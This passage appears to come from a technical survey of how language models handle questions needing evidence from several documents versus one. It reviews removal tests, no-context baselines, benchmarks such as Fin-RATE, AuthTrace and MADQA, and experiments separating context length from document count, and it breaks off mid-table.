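A removal test checks directly whether a question needs several documents. The tester deletes one piece of the evidence for a question the model answered correctly, then asks the question again. If the model still answers correctly, it didn't need that piece.

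In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the test to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. For each correctly answered question, they calculated the share of deletions that made the answer fail. The average of these shares is the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR). If only one of the four deletions for a four-hop question makes the answer fail, that question contributes 25% to the average. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of irrelevant text. All figures are percentages averaged over the three models.

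| Dataset | BNR | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, irrelevant text deleted | Accuracy, one piece of evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |

The control shows that the deletion itself did little harm. But most answers survived the loss of evidence, even on MuSiQue.

HotpotQA's 16.6% is too low for one-paragraph shortcuts to explain. If a model took every answer from a single paragraph, deleting that paragraph would break the answer and deleting the other wouldn't, so BNR would be 50%. With two deletions per question, a rate of 16.6% means that at least two-thirds of the correct answers survived both deletions, made one at a time. For those questions, either the model remembered or guessed the answer, or the remaining text still contained it, which is possible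 because the HotpotQA deletions removed only an article's annotated sentences.

An experiment on 73 MuSiQue questions suggests that memory matters a great deal. When Tao and colleagues replaced the people and things in each chain with invented ones and rewrote the evidence to match, BNR rose from 23.3% to 57.9%. The rewriting also split some facts into several statements, so memory may not account for the whole rise. They then added complete false trails. For a question about a manuscript by a man's son, for example, the text also described one by his nephew and said where it was on display. With every kind of false trail added, BNR reached 91.3%.

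In the full rebuilt set of 790 questions, BNR was 94.4%, and the three models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% correctly. A low BNR on the original questions therefore means that the original scores are a poor measure of whether these models can combine evidence, not that the models can't do it.

The test gives a different result on long reports and papers. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) covers 358 questions whose evidence lies on two or more pages of one document. This is k = 1 in the terms used for collections, so it tests the need for several pages, not several documents. Given only the evidence pages, as text and images, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 39.2% of the questions correctly. A search tool then ranked the pages by their similarity to the question. Removing the lowest-ranked evidence page reduced accuracy by 20.7 points (95% interval 15.2 to 26.6),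 to 18.5%. Removing the highest-ranked one instead reduced it to 15.9%.

Some wrong answers became right after the deletion, so the number of right answers that became wrong exceeds the net fall. At least 20.7 / 39.2 = 53% of the correct answers therefore depended on the lowest-ranked page. This is well above the 27.4% for MuSiQue, although the models and questions both differ.

Some of the 18.5% of answers that remained may come from memory or lucky guesses. In other cases, the remaining pages may repeat the missing fact, or the annotators may have marked a page as evidence that supports the answer but isn't needed for it. A second benchmark in the same study, LongDocURL, doesn't require its annotated pages to be a minimal set. Removing the lowest-ranked page turned 19.6% of all answers on that benchmark from right to wrong, while removing the highest-ranked page did so for 43.2%. Many of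 the lower-ranked pages may have been unnecessary.

A complete drop in accuracy can also be misleading. Deleting the page that states the answer makes a question unanswerable even if it needs only that page, so each piece of evidence has to be deleted in turn. Even then, a question may need two pages for a trivial reason. In one example from *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*, a sentence describing a method runs across two pages, with the method's name, PKG, at the bottom of the first and the description at the top of the second. The question can't be answered without both pages, although it only requires reading one sentence.

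*XHotpotQA* (2026) proposes a stricter calculation for two-hop questions. If M is the model's score, b the paragraph with the linking fact and t the paragraph with the answer, then

gain = M(b and t) − max{M(b), M(t), M(neither)}.

Suppose a model scores 80% with both paragraphs, 35% with only b, 65% with only t and 30% with neither. The gain is 15 points, the difference between 80% and the next-best score, 65%. Comparing 80% with only the 35% for b would give 45 points. A positive gain shows that having both paragraphs helps, but the paper notes that it doesn't prove the model reasoned through both steps.

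### LongBench v2 without its documents

Removing all the documents at once is a cruder test, but it requires no annotation of the evidence. Bai and colleagues gave five models only the LongBench v2 questions, each with its four options. In the table, "added" is how many points each model's score rose when it also received the documents.

| Model | Single-document, no context | Added by documents | Multi-document, no context | Added by documents |
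|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 30.9% | 0.0 | 21.6% | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.4% | 3.5 | 26.4% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 33.7% | 6.9 | 31.2% | 4.0 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 33.7% | 8.0 | 27.2% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 8.6 | 25.6% | 18.4 |

Without context, GPT-4o scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on multi-document questions but 15 points above it on single-document ones. The 14.4-point difference between the two scores has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions the benchmark contains.

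Bai and colleagues think that some of the documents were probably in the models' training data. This is plausible for the single-document category, which has many questions about novels. They also checked 70 questions from the whole benchmark and failed to find the answers to 67 of them in 15 minutes of web searching. This makes it less likely that models had memorized the answers, but a model that has learned a novel's plot can still work out an answer that nobody has published. Some single-document questions may also have had wrong options that were easy to eliminate. GPT-4o's score of 48.6% on single-document questions therefore includes many answers that it could give without reading the documents.

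When given the documents, GPT-4o scored 4.6 points lower on multi-document questions than on single-document ones. Yet the documents raised its multi-document score by more than twice as much as its single-document score, and four of the five models gained more from them on multi-document questions. GPT-4o's larger gain does not mean it was twice as good at using several documents as at using one.

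One problem, as on the original LongBench, is that a question answered from memory can't register a gain. Suppose a model knows a share m of the answers, can work out a share c of the rest from the documents, and guesses among four options whenever it is stuck. The documents then add

0.75 × (1 − m) × c.

The same reading ability, c, produces a smaller gain when m is larger. GPT-4o's no-context scores imply m = 20% for single-document questions and about 1% for multi-document ones. Solving for c gives 14% and 25%, so the ratio between the categories shrinks from 2.1 to 1.7. This correction assumes that memory and reading succeed independently. If GPT-4o tended to answer the easier questions from memory, the rest were harder than average, and 14% understates how well it reads single documents.

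The gain is also a net figure, because documents can correct some of a model's answers and cause it to miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. GLM-4-9B-Chat's gain of zero on single-document questions could mean that the documents had no effect or that they corrected as many answers as they spoiled. The samples are also small. If the four GPT-4o scores were independent, the 9.8-point difference between its two gains would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The true margin is probably narrower because the same questions appear with and without documents, but calculating it requires the individual answers.

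Finally, a model's score without the documents depends on the prompt. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) uses a prompt for MuSiQue that tells models to rely only on the documents and to mark a question as unanswerable if they don't contain the answer. Without documents, a model that followed this prompt would score near zero even if it remembered the answers. A test of what the model remembers therefore needs a prompt that asks for its best guess.

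Memory doesn't always favor single-document questions. On the original LongBench, it probably favored the English multi-document ones, which came from Wikipedia.

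## Both kinds of question over the same collection

Drawing single-document and multi-document questions from one collection largely removes the differences in subject, style and prior knowledge that complicate the LongBench comparisons. If a model is weak on accounting terms or saw the documents in training, that affects its scores on both kinds of question.

The two kinds of question still differ in other ways. For the three invented company reports, the margin question still requires more work than the question about Birch's profit. Multi-document answers also tend to contain more points, which lowers scores if graders give credit only for complete answers.

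### Company filings in Fin-RATE

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, tested 17 language models on filings that 43 companies made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2020 and 2025. The team split the filings into chunks along their standard headings, such as "Risk Factors", and produced 2,500 questions of each of three types:

- Single-chunk questions ask about one section of one filing.
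- Tracking questions follow one company over several years and use 3.0 chunks on average.
- Comparison questions cover companies in the same sector and year and use 5.6 chunks on average.

One comparison question is how Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, and Veracyte, a medical-test company, described the effects of COVID-19 in their 2020 risk disclosures. Eagle Materials described possible harm, while Veracyte described harm that had already happened.

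In the main experiment, models received only the chunks they needed, and accuracy was the share of answers that were fully correct and complete. Based on the average of the 17 models' published scores, accuracy fell by 14.4 percentage points on tracking questions and 18.6 points on comparison questions, which had more chunks. In relative terms, the falls were 50% and 65%. The paper's abstract gives the two figures in the wrong order and as percentages, with 18.60% for tracking and 14.35% for comparison.

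| Model | Single-chunk | Tracking | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0% | 43.5% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 32.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.2% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.9% | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.5% | 10.2% | 2.4% |
| Fin-R1 (trained for finance) | 57.5% | 9.7% | 3.3% |
| Average of all 17 models | 28.8% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
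| Human experts | 92.4% | 85.9% | 82.7% |

Results varied widely around the average. Fin-R1 had the best single-chunk score but lost 54 points on comparisons, while GPT-5 lost none. The human experts lost 7 to 10 points, so the multi-document questions are probably somewhat harder in themselves.

Part of the average drop comes from off-topic, irrelevant or empty responses, which made up 1.4% of all answers to single-chunk questions, 15.6% for tracking and 23.2% for comparison. For five of the 17 models, they made up more than half of the answers to comparison questions. These failures may reflect difficulty with handling long inputs more than difficulty with combining documents.

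GPT-5's steady accuracy also needs qualifying. Its share of fully correct answers was the same on single-chunk questions and comparisons, but its share of incorrect answers rose from 15% to 29% as partly correct answers became rarer. Three models graded every answer, and Jiang and colleagues weighted their verdicts to match human graders as closely as possible. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 70% of the weight on single-chunk questions, but GPT-5 had 74% on the other two types, so it largely graded its own multi-document answers. If it scores its own answers too generously, this would hide a drop in accuracy. Web search is a less likely explanation for the steady accuracy, since GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower with it than without it.

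The graders also labelled the errors. Compared with single-chunk questions, comparison questions produced 4,834 more unsupported comparisons and 3,964 more mix-ups of companies or other names. In one example, a model credited the water company Cadiz with another company's improved finances. On tracking questions, models commonly misread the question's purpose, often by summarizing each year instead of describing the change. Another model found the right percentages, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year. Some of these increases are unavoidable, because a question about one company offers little chance to confuse two. The counts show which new mistakes multi-document questions make possible, but not how much each one contributes to the drop.

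Length is the most serious confounding factor in Fin-RATE. The text for a single-chunk question averages 802 words, compared with 35,698 for tracking and 43,674 for comparison. Comparison questions have both more chunks and more words than tracking questions, so either could explain the order of the two drops. More chunks also don't necessarily mean more documents. A comparison of two companies can use several sections of each annual report, so six chunks may come from only two filings. Separating the effect of length from that of document count requires experiments that hold length fixed.

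When models had to find the evidence themselves, even GPT-5 did worse on multi-document questions. With one search method that supplied five chunks, it scored 26.2% on single-chunk questions, 14.0% on tracking and 10.8% on comparisons, using samples of 500 questions each. With the best search method for each type, the top ten results contained under 10% of the needed evidence for comparison questions and about 45% for each of the other two types.

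### Difficulty scores in LiveRAG

*LiveRAG* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025) contains 895 questions from a competition in which teams built systems to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of web pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 758 of the questions from one page each and 137 from two pages each. All teams had to use the same language model, Falcon3-10B, to write their answers. Carmel and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how hard each question was.

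The competition gave different teams different sets of questions, with some overlap, so average scores aren't directly comparable. The researchers instead used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a skill θ for each system, along with a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a* for each question. The probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When skill equals difficulty, p is 50%. A higher *b* means that a system needs more skill to reach 50%. A higher *a* means that p rises more steeply with skill, so the question better separates strong systems from weak ones.

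| Questions | Number | Average difficulty | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-document | 758 | −1.083 | 0.062 |
| Two-document | 137 | 0.091 | −0.212 |

The two-document questions were harder by 1.17 units. These units don't translate directly into percentage points, but the average single-document question is close to the median difficulty of −0.96, while the average two-document question is almost in the hardest quarter, which starts at 0.24. One passage in the paper describes low values as difficult, but the paper's examples and the correlation of −0.97 between difficulty and average score show that higher values mean harder questions.

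The discrimination values are less clear. In the formula, a negative *a* would mean that better systems do worse, but Carmel and colleagues interpret the lower average only as weaker discrimination. The published values may be logarithms of *a*, in which case the averages correspond to about 1.06 and 0.81. Two-document questions would then be somewhat worse at separating systems, perhaps because most systems did badly on them.

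Single-document and two-document questions differ in what they ask as well as in the number of documents, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adding a second document. Every two-document question asks for a comparison or for two aspects of one subject, while single-document questions ask for facts, definitions, lists or explanations. One of the hardest examples asks how the singers Amália Rodrigues and Gene Chandler both showed good artistic intuition. A system must find a page on each singer and then mention the same career decisions as the reference answer. It could fail at either step, and a difficulty score doesn't show which.

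### Finding evidence and writing the answer

AuthTrace can separate the two stages. Wu and colleagues wrote 2,099 questions about 860 works by five modern Chinese prose writers. Each question concerns a single writer, so the distractors share the style and recurring themes of the evidence. Of these questions, 1,285 have a fan-in (*k*) of 1, 552 have *k* = 2 and 262 have *k* ≥ 3.

GLM-5.1 answered every question, but different systems chose its evidence. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 3, and the researchers rescaled the grades to a range of 0 to 100. The scores are therefore average grades, not percentages of correct answers.

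| Evidence given to the model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the question and author's name | 6.5 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Annotated quotations only | 81.6 | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| HippoRAG2, which follows links between names and ideas | 78.6 | 58.9 | 44.1 |
| LLM-Wiki, which first organizes the works by theme | 73.0 | 60.9 | 52.1 |
| Simple search for similar passages | 72.8 | 43.0 | 32.7 |
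| EverMemOS, which first extracts events | 53.9 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The row for annotated quotations shows how well the model writes answers when it has the right evidence. The model's score fell by 11.8 points from *k* = 1 to *k* ≥ 3. The quotations are short, so a long context can't explain the drop. Most of it, 10.5 points, came between one document and two. A change in the type of question fits this pattern better than a difficulty that grows with each extra document, which should have kept lowering the score noticeably. Questions at *k* = 1 ask for details in one essay, while those at higher *k* ask about themes, contrasts or changes in the writer's views.

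The rising no-context baseline suggests the same thing. Without any evidence, a model can earn partial credit for a general answer about a writer's themes, but it usually can't answer a question about a particular essay that way. Adding the quotations raised the score by 75.1 points at k = 1 and by 50.8 at k ≥ 3. The 11.8-point drop may therefore understate how much less the model gained from evidence spread over several works.

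Finding the evidence caused a larger loss. With simple search, scores fell below the annotated-quotation score by 8.8 points at k = 1, 28.1 at k = 2 and 37.1 at k ≥ 3. LLM-Wiki's shortfall grew much less, from 8.6 to 17.7 points. The same model wrote the answers in both cases, so the difference comes from the search systems. The annotated-quotation score isn't a strict upper limit, however, because the text surrounding the quotations can help a model interpret them.

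Simple search did so badly because it missed much of the evidence when *k* was above 1. It found 91.0% of the annotated evidence at k = 1, 54.9% at k = 2 and 31.9% at k ≥ 3. This average share would have stayed at 91% if each piece of evidence had remained equally easy to find, so each piece must have become harder to find as *k* rose. A broad question resembles any one passage less closely, and all the evidence had to fit into ten passages of 300 characters. Raising the limit from five passages to fifteen increased the overall score from 54.8 to 61.4, even though more of the text was irrelevant.

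Wu and colleagues also calculate how much each system's decline exceeds the decline with annotated quotations. For simple search, they report an extra loss of 40.6 "pp", which normally means percentage points, but the figure is the difference between two relative drops (55.1% and 14.5%). The extra loss is 28.3 points on the grading scale.

The testers also gave the model up to 150,000 characters of a writer's work, and it scored between 27.4 and 28.0 for every group. They added works in order of filename until they reached the limit, which left out about three-quarters of Lu Xun's text, so many questions probably lacked some or all of their evidence. The similar scores therefore don't show that the model handled one document and several equally well.

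### Several pages of one document or several documents

In Fin-RATE, LiveRAG and AuthTrace, questions that need more documents usually require more work. A fairer comparison would use only questions that need several pieces of evidence, with that evidence in one document for some questions and spread across several for others. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) makes this comparison with MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 human-written questions on 800 PDF documents. The paper calls a question "multi-hop" if it needs more than one page, whether or not the pages form a chain.

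Five models averaged 75.7% on multi-hop questions across documents and 61.2% on those within one document, the reverse of the usual gap. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GLM-4.6V.

The figures cover 186 questions of each type. According to the main text, however, 8.3% of all questions are multi-hop within one document and 9.0% are multi-hop across documents, or about 187 and 203 questions. The analysis therefore seems to leave out about 17 cross-document questions. Even if every model had answered all of these incorrectly, the cross-document average would be about 69%, still well above the single-document average of 61.2%. Chance in the selection of questions is also unlikely to explain the 14.5-point difference, which has a margin of error of no more than about 9 points.

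How a system searches matters more. The collection has 12.2 million tokens, so most systems look for relevant pages instead of reading everything. The table below shows results on the benchmark's 500-question test set. An "agent" here is a model that can run a keyword search, look at the pages it finds and search again.

| System | Multi-hop, one document | Multi-hop, several documents |
|---|---|---|
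| Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent | 66.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro agent | 66.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 agent | 60.1% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.6V agent | 37.1% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 with OpenAI's file search | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| People using the agents' search tool | 79.6% | 72.0% |
| People given the evidence pages | 100.0% | 98.0% |

GPT-5 scored 14 points higher on multi-document questions than on single-document ones as an agent, but 11 points lower with OpenAI's file search, which doesn't let the model keep searching. Of the 19 systems that the paper classes as agentic, 16 did better on multi-document questions. People did better on single-document questions when they had to search, but got nearly everything right when they were given the pages, so their gap came mostly from searching.

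The paper suggests that cross-document questions are easier because they often call for an explicit comparison, such as which of two events happened first, which makes it clear what to look for. Questions within one document may require a system to connect distant sections without such guidance. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it by measuring performance on explicit comparison questions both within one document and across several.

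Explicit comparisons can also be easier to guess. In one example, a system must say which of two lesson plans has the lower suggested instructor ratio, and it has a 50% chance of being right even if it finds neither figure. But guessing is unlikely to account for the whole gap. If cross-document questions were otherwise as hard as single-document ones, and no single-document question had only two possible answers, about three-quarters of the cross-document questions would need to have two possible answers to raise accuracy from 61.2% to 75.7%.

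#### Similarity between evidence pages

The researchers also measured how much the evidence pages differed in meaning. They used a model to convert each page into a vector (a list of numbers) and calculated the *cosine distance* between the vectors, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Pages with similar content have a distance near 0. The number of questions is in parentheses.

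| Distance in meaning | One document | Several documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 72.4% (29) | 80.0% (18) |
| 0.15 to 0.3 | 71.1% (38) | 80.0% (17) |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 56.9% (51) | 77.7% (26) |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 64.0% (45) | 77.2% (43) |
| 0.6 or more | 34.8% (23) | 72.4% (82) |

Within one document, accuracy fell from 72.4% for the most similar pages to 34.8% for the least similar, while across documents it fell from 80.0% to 72.4%. Greater similarity can't explain why cross-document questions were easier, because 82 of them are in the least similar group, compared with 23 of the questions within one document. If the single-document questions had the same mix of similarity levels as the cross-document ones, their average would be about 52%, and the gap would widen from 14.5 points to 24. This estimate relies heavily on those 23 questions, so the exact size of the wider gap is uncertain.

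In MADQA, the number of pages between pieces of evidence had almost no relationship with accuracy. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DocScope*, gave models whole PDFs, averaging 51 pages, and asked 1,124 questions, each about a single document. In their test, by contrast, accuracy fell substantially as the gaps between evidence pages grew and as the evidence formed more separate clusters. It also tended to fall as the number of evidence pages rose, but less consistently.

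The difference may come from how the models reached the evidence. A MADQA agent can go straight from page 3 to page 90 if its search finds both, while a model in DocScope has all the pages between them in its context. But the DocScope trends don't isolate the effect of distance, because large gaps occur only in long documents and a question with four clusters of evidence has at least four evidence pages.

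DocScope also shows that a model can find the right pages in one document and still fail to use them. When Feng and colleagues supplied the evidence pages, accuracy rose by 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.6 points for Qwen3-VL-235B. Writing out the relevant facts helped all four tested models most, so reading tables, charts and text correctly was a bigger obstacle than finding the pages. Even with the facts written out, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 8% of the questions wrong and the much smaller Ministral3-8B got 21% wrong, so models also make errors in combining facts at k = 1.

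#### What changes when both kinds are multi-hop

On MADQA, multi-document questions look harder than single-document questions that need only one page, but easier than those that need several. The error rate for the four best systems was about 13% on questions with a single piece of evidence and about 35% on multi-hop questions within one document. On multi-hop questions across documents, the Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 agents had error rates of 18% to 27%.

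For these agents, needing a second piece of evidence seems to add more difficulty than having that evidence in another document. The same can't be said of GPT-5 with OpenAI's file search, which still did worse when the evidence was in different documents. The comparison also doesn't hold everything else equal, because the two kinds of multi-hop question can differ in how many pages they need and in whether they state what to compare.

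## More documents at the same total length

Adding documents to a context normally makes it longer too, as in Fin-RATE. Separating the two effects requires one experiment that increases the length while keeping the number of documents fixed, and another that increases the number of documents while keeping the total length fixed.

### Longer contexts with the same evidence

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and inserted irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. The four tasks were adding three of 50 listed numbers, solving school mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and writing code. All the evidence stayed in one block at the start of the context, so a model never had to collect it from several places.

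To check that the models could still find the evidence, the researchers asked them to copy it word for word. In contexts below 15,000 tokens, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, failed to copy it exactly in at most 8.2% of problems. But adding 7,500 tokens of essays as filler reduced Mistral's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 70.6% to 43.4%, and adding 26,250 reduced it to 35.5%.

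Essays might distract a model, so the team also tried blank spaces and then filler that the models couldn't use. A language model processes each token by drawing on other tokens in its context, an operation called *attention*. *Masking* a token prevents the model from drawing on it, so masked filler only increases the distance between the evidence and the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 30,000 tokens of filler.

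| Model | Filler | Adding numbers | Mathematics | Multiple choice | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Masked | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Masked | −34.0 | −15.1 | −11.8 | −7.9 |
| GPT-4o | Spaces | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Spaces | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

The two larger commercial models lost much less, and Gemini improved on mathematics. GPT-4o's 3.1-point drop on code is five problems out of 164. Du and colleagues also tested a Claude model, but its published results for two tasks are identical, which is probably a copying error.

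In another test, the spaces came before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. No test removed both the distance and the visible filler, so the effect of "length alone" may come from both.

These results show that a longer context can lower scores even when the evidence is in one place and easy to find. The effect may be larger or smaller in the models of late 2026, since the results differed between the small and large models.

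Models also do worse at greater length in tests on ordinary documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), nearly all of 26 models did worse with 128,000 tokens than with 32,000, and three Llama models lost more than 25 points. But longer contexts in such tests often contain more documents too, so a tester can attribute the loss to length only by keeping the number of documents fixed.

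The position of the evidence matters too. *Lost in the Middle*, the 2023 study by Liu, Lin and colleagues, made this widely known by moving one useful passage through a series of others. Models tended to do best when the passage was at the beginning or end. Removing documents from a context may move the remaining evidence to an easier or harder position, so a fair test of document count has to keep both the evidence's position and the total length constant.

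### Fewer documents, each with more text

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, designed a test that does both. They had in mind systems that search for passages and give them to a model, where a developer can choose between short extracts from many documents and longer extracts from a few. They used questions from MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. Each question comes with paragraphs from different Wikipedia articles, 20 for MuSiQue and 10 for 2WikiMultihopQA. The researchers then changed the context as follows:

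1. They kept every evidence paragraph and removed some of the distractors at random. For MuSiQue, this reduced the number of documents from 20 to 15, 10, 8 and finally the two to four evidence documents. For 2WikiMultihopQA, the numbers were 10, 8, 4 and 2. Each smaller set was part of the larger ones.
2. They extended the remaining paragraphs, both evidence and distractors, with the text before and after them in their Wikipedia articles until the context had its original number of tokens.
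3. They kept the evidence in similar positions in every version of the context.

The average MuSiQue context has about 2,400 tokens, or 120 per document with 20 documents and 800 per document with three. For each question, the number of documents (*N*) changes while total length (*L*) and fan-in (*k*) stay the same.

The eight models were Llama-3.3 70B, Llama-3.2 3B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, two sizes of Gemma 2, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Almost all did better with fewer documents. Levy and colleagues report average improvements of 5% to 10% on MuSiQue and 10% to 20% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The smaller models also improved, but by less. Qwen2.5 scored about the same however many documents it received.

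The paper doesn't specify whether these percentages are relative changes or differences in F1 points. Its detailed results for an older model, Llama-3.1 70B, give a better idea of how large the changes are. The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for MuSiQue questions, grouped by context length.

| Tokens in context | 2–4 documents | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 41 | 40 |
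| 2,000 to 2,500 | 38 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 31 |
| 2,500 to 3,000 | 37 | 35 | 35 | 30 | 28 |
| Over 3,000 | 30 | 29 | 26 | 28 | 28 |

Scores fall by 2 to 9 points between the fewest documents and 20, depending on the group. The unweighted average drop across the four groups is about 6 points, or 15% in relative terms. Adding four to six distractors to the evidence documents, for a total of eight, accounts for only one of those points. Most of the drop occurs as the number of documents rises from 8 to 20.

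Scores also fall from the top of the table to the bottom, by 15 points in the column with the fewest documents. This drop is larger than the effect of document count, but the rows contain different questions, and the questions with longer contexts may be harder for other reasons.

These results come from the version of the paper that covers both datasets. Levy and colleagues' abstract in the proceedings of a 2025 conference names Qwen2, not Qwen2.5, as the model that stayed steady. In the fuller version, they tested both generations and found the same pattern in each. Although Qwen2.5 72B stayed steady, it scored lower than some other models when given only the evidence paragraphs. Its F1 on MuSiQue was 45, compared with 54 for Llama-3.3 70B and 52 for the larger Gemma 2.

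GPT-4o's results are harder to trust. Given only the evidence, it scored 20 on 2WikiMultihopQA, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 65. The paper suggests that GPT-4o's size led to overfitting, meaning that it fit its training data too closely. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt let models declare a question unanswerable, and GPT-4o did so too often.

The prompt prohibited outside knowledge, which also weakens the paper's check for memorized answers. Every model had an F1 of 8 or less without documents. The researchers take this as a sign that memorized answers didn't affect the results, but it is weak evidence under such a prompt, as with the similar prompt in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*. Memorized answers probably didn't cause the drop, since the questions are the same at every document count, but they could have made it smaller by letting models answer correctly regardless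 of the context.

The experiment nevertheless rules out the explanation that only the number of tokens matters, because most models' scores changed even though the total length didn't. Consistent with this, *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found that more than doubling the length of each item barely changed success rates when the number of items stayed the same.

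### What the added text changes

Levy and colleagues conclude that handling several documents is a separate challenge from handling a long context. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because removing a document changes more than the document count.

Suppose a context holds summaries of 20 annual reports, including those of Alder, Birch and Cedar, and the question is which of these three companies has the highest operating margin. A tester removes the other 17 summaries and fills the space with pages about pensions and leases from the three companies' own reports. The number of documents falls from 20 to 3, but the change also removes 17 operating profits that a model could have confused with the right ones.

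Even a small risk of confusion could produce the published drop. If each of the 17 unneeded figures independently had a 1% chance of misleading the model, the model would avoid them all with probability 0.99¹⁷, or 84%. The 16% loss is close to the 15% average for Llama-3.1 70B. The boundaries between documents have no effect in this example, so 17 similar figures in one long report would cause the same loss.

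This concern is serious for MuSiQue because its designers chose distractors that resemble evidence. More text from the same article as an evidence document may confuse a model less than these distractors do, since it usually covers other aspects of the same subject. It could also confuse the model more, for example if it gives several dates for the same person. The added text may contain useful background or repeat the answer. Without a measure of how confusing each version is, the experiment can't separate the effects of the number of documents and their content.

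The paper's test with random distractors shows that the effect of adding documents depends on what they contain. When the researchers replaced the related distractors with randomly selected Wikipedia paragraphs, the larger models did better on MuSiQue as the number of documents rose. This is probably because unrelated paragraphs are easier to ignore than the text they displace, which comes from the same articles as the evidence.

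Random distractors had the opposite effect on 2WikiMultihopQA, where scores fell sharply as their number rose. Levy and colleagues point out that evidence documents in this dataset have only about two sentences each, compared with about ten in MuSiQue. They suggest that models rely on background information in the other documents when the evidence is so brief. That could explain why random distractors are worse than related ones, but not why adding related ones also lowered scores. Alternatively, the models may benefit from the text added around the short evidence paragraphs. More documents leave less room for this text, so scores would fall with either type of distractor. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

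The other limit is that each question's fan-in, k, stays the same at every document count and is never 1. The results therefore show how changing N affects multi-document questions, but don't compare them with single-document questions. Document count could explain part of the gap between the two types only if multi-document questions came with more documents or if each additional document harmed them more. Benchmarks often meet the first condition. Testing the second would require repeating the experiment with single-document questions.

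The contexts are also short by current standards. They contain about 2,400 tokens, less than 2% of the 128,000 that many long-context tests use, and at most 20 documents. The study shows that most of the tested models were sensitive to how a short context was divided, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of adding hundreds of full reports.

### How training treats document boundaries

How a given amount of text is divided into documents can matter even though the model receives all of it as one sequence. One possible reason is *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text.

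Developers usually train on sequences of a fixed length, and most documents are much shorter. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of the documents in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, exceed 2,000 tokens. To avoid wasting space, developers *pack* several documents into each sequence. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) explains that special tokens usually mark the start or end of each document. A long document may also continue into the next sequence.

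In standard training, each token can draw on everything before it in the sequence, including unrelated documents. Developers can prevent this with a mask. If *d(i)* is the document that contains token *i*, then token *i* can use token *j* only if

j ≤ i and d(j) = d(i).

With three documents of 100 tokens each, standard causal attention allows 45,150 pairs of tokens, counting each token paired with itself. Masking attention between documents removes about two-thirds of these pairs, leaving 15,150. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) calls this intra-document causal masking and found that an efficient implementation slowed training by only 4%.

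*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used such a mask, which made little difference in standard pre-training but was important in later training on very long sequences. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3's developers packed documents without one.

Both approaches could give a model little practice at connecting documents. If neighboring documents are chosen at random, an earlier one rarely helps to predict the next, and if a mask separates them, the model can't use the earlier one at all. A prompt containing several related reports then requires the model to make connections it rarely made in pre-training. This might explain why models have trouble with many documents, but it is a conjecture. Prompts usually separate documents with titles or tags, not with the special tokens used in training, so habits a model learned at those tokens may not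 carry over.

Experiments with masks don't fit the conjecture neatly. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) compares further training with and without masks on sequences of 64,000 tokens:

| Test | No masks | Masks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding specific items | 97.4 | 96.0 |
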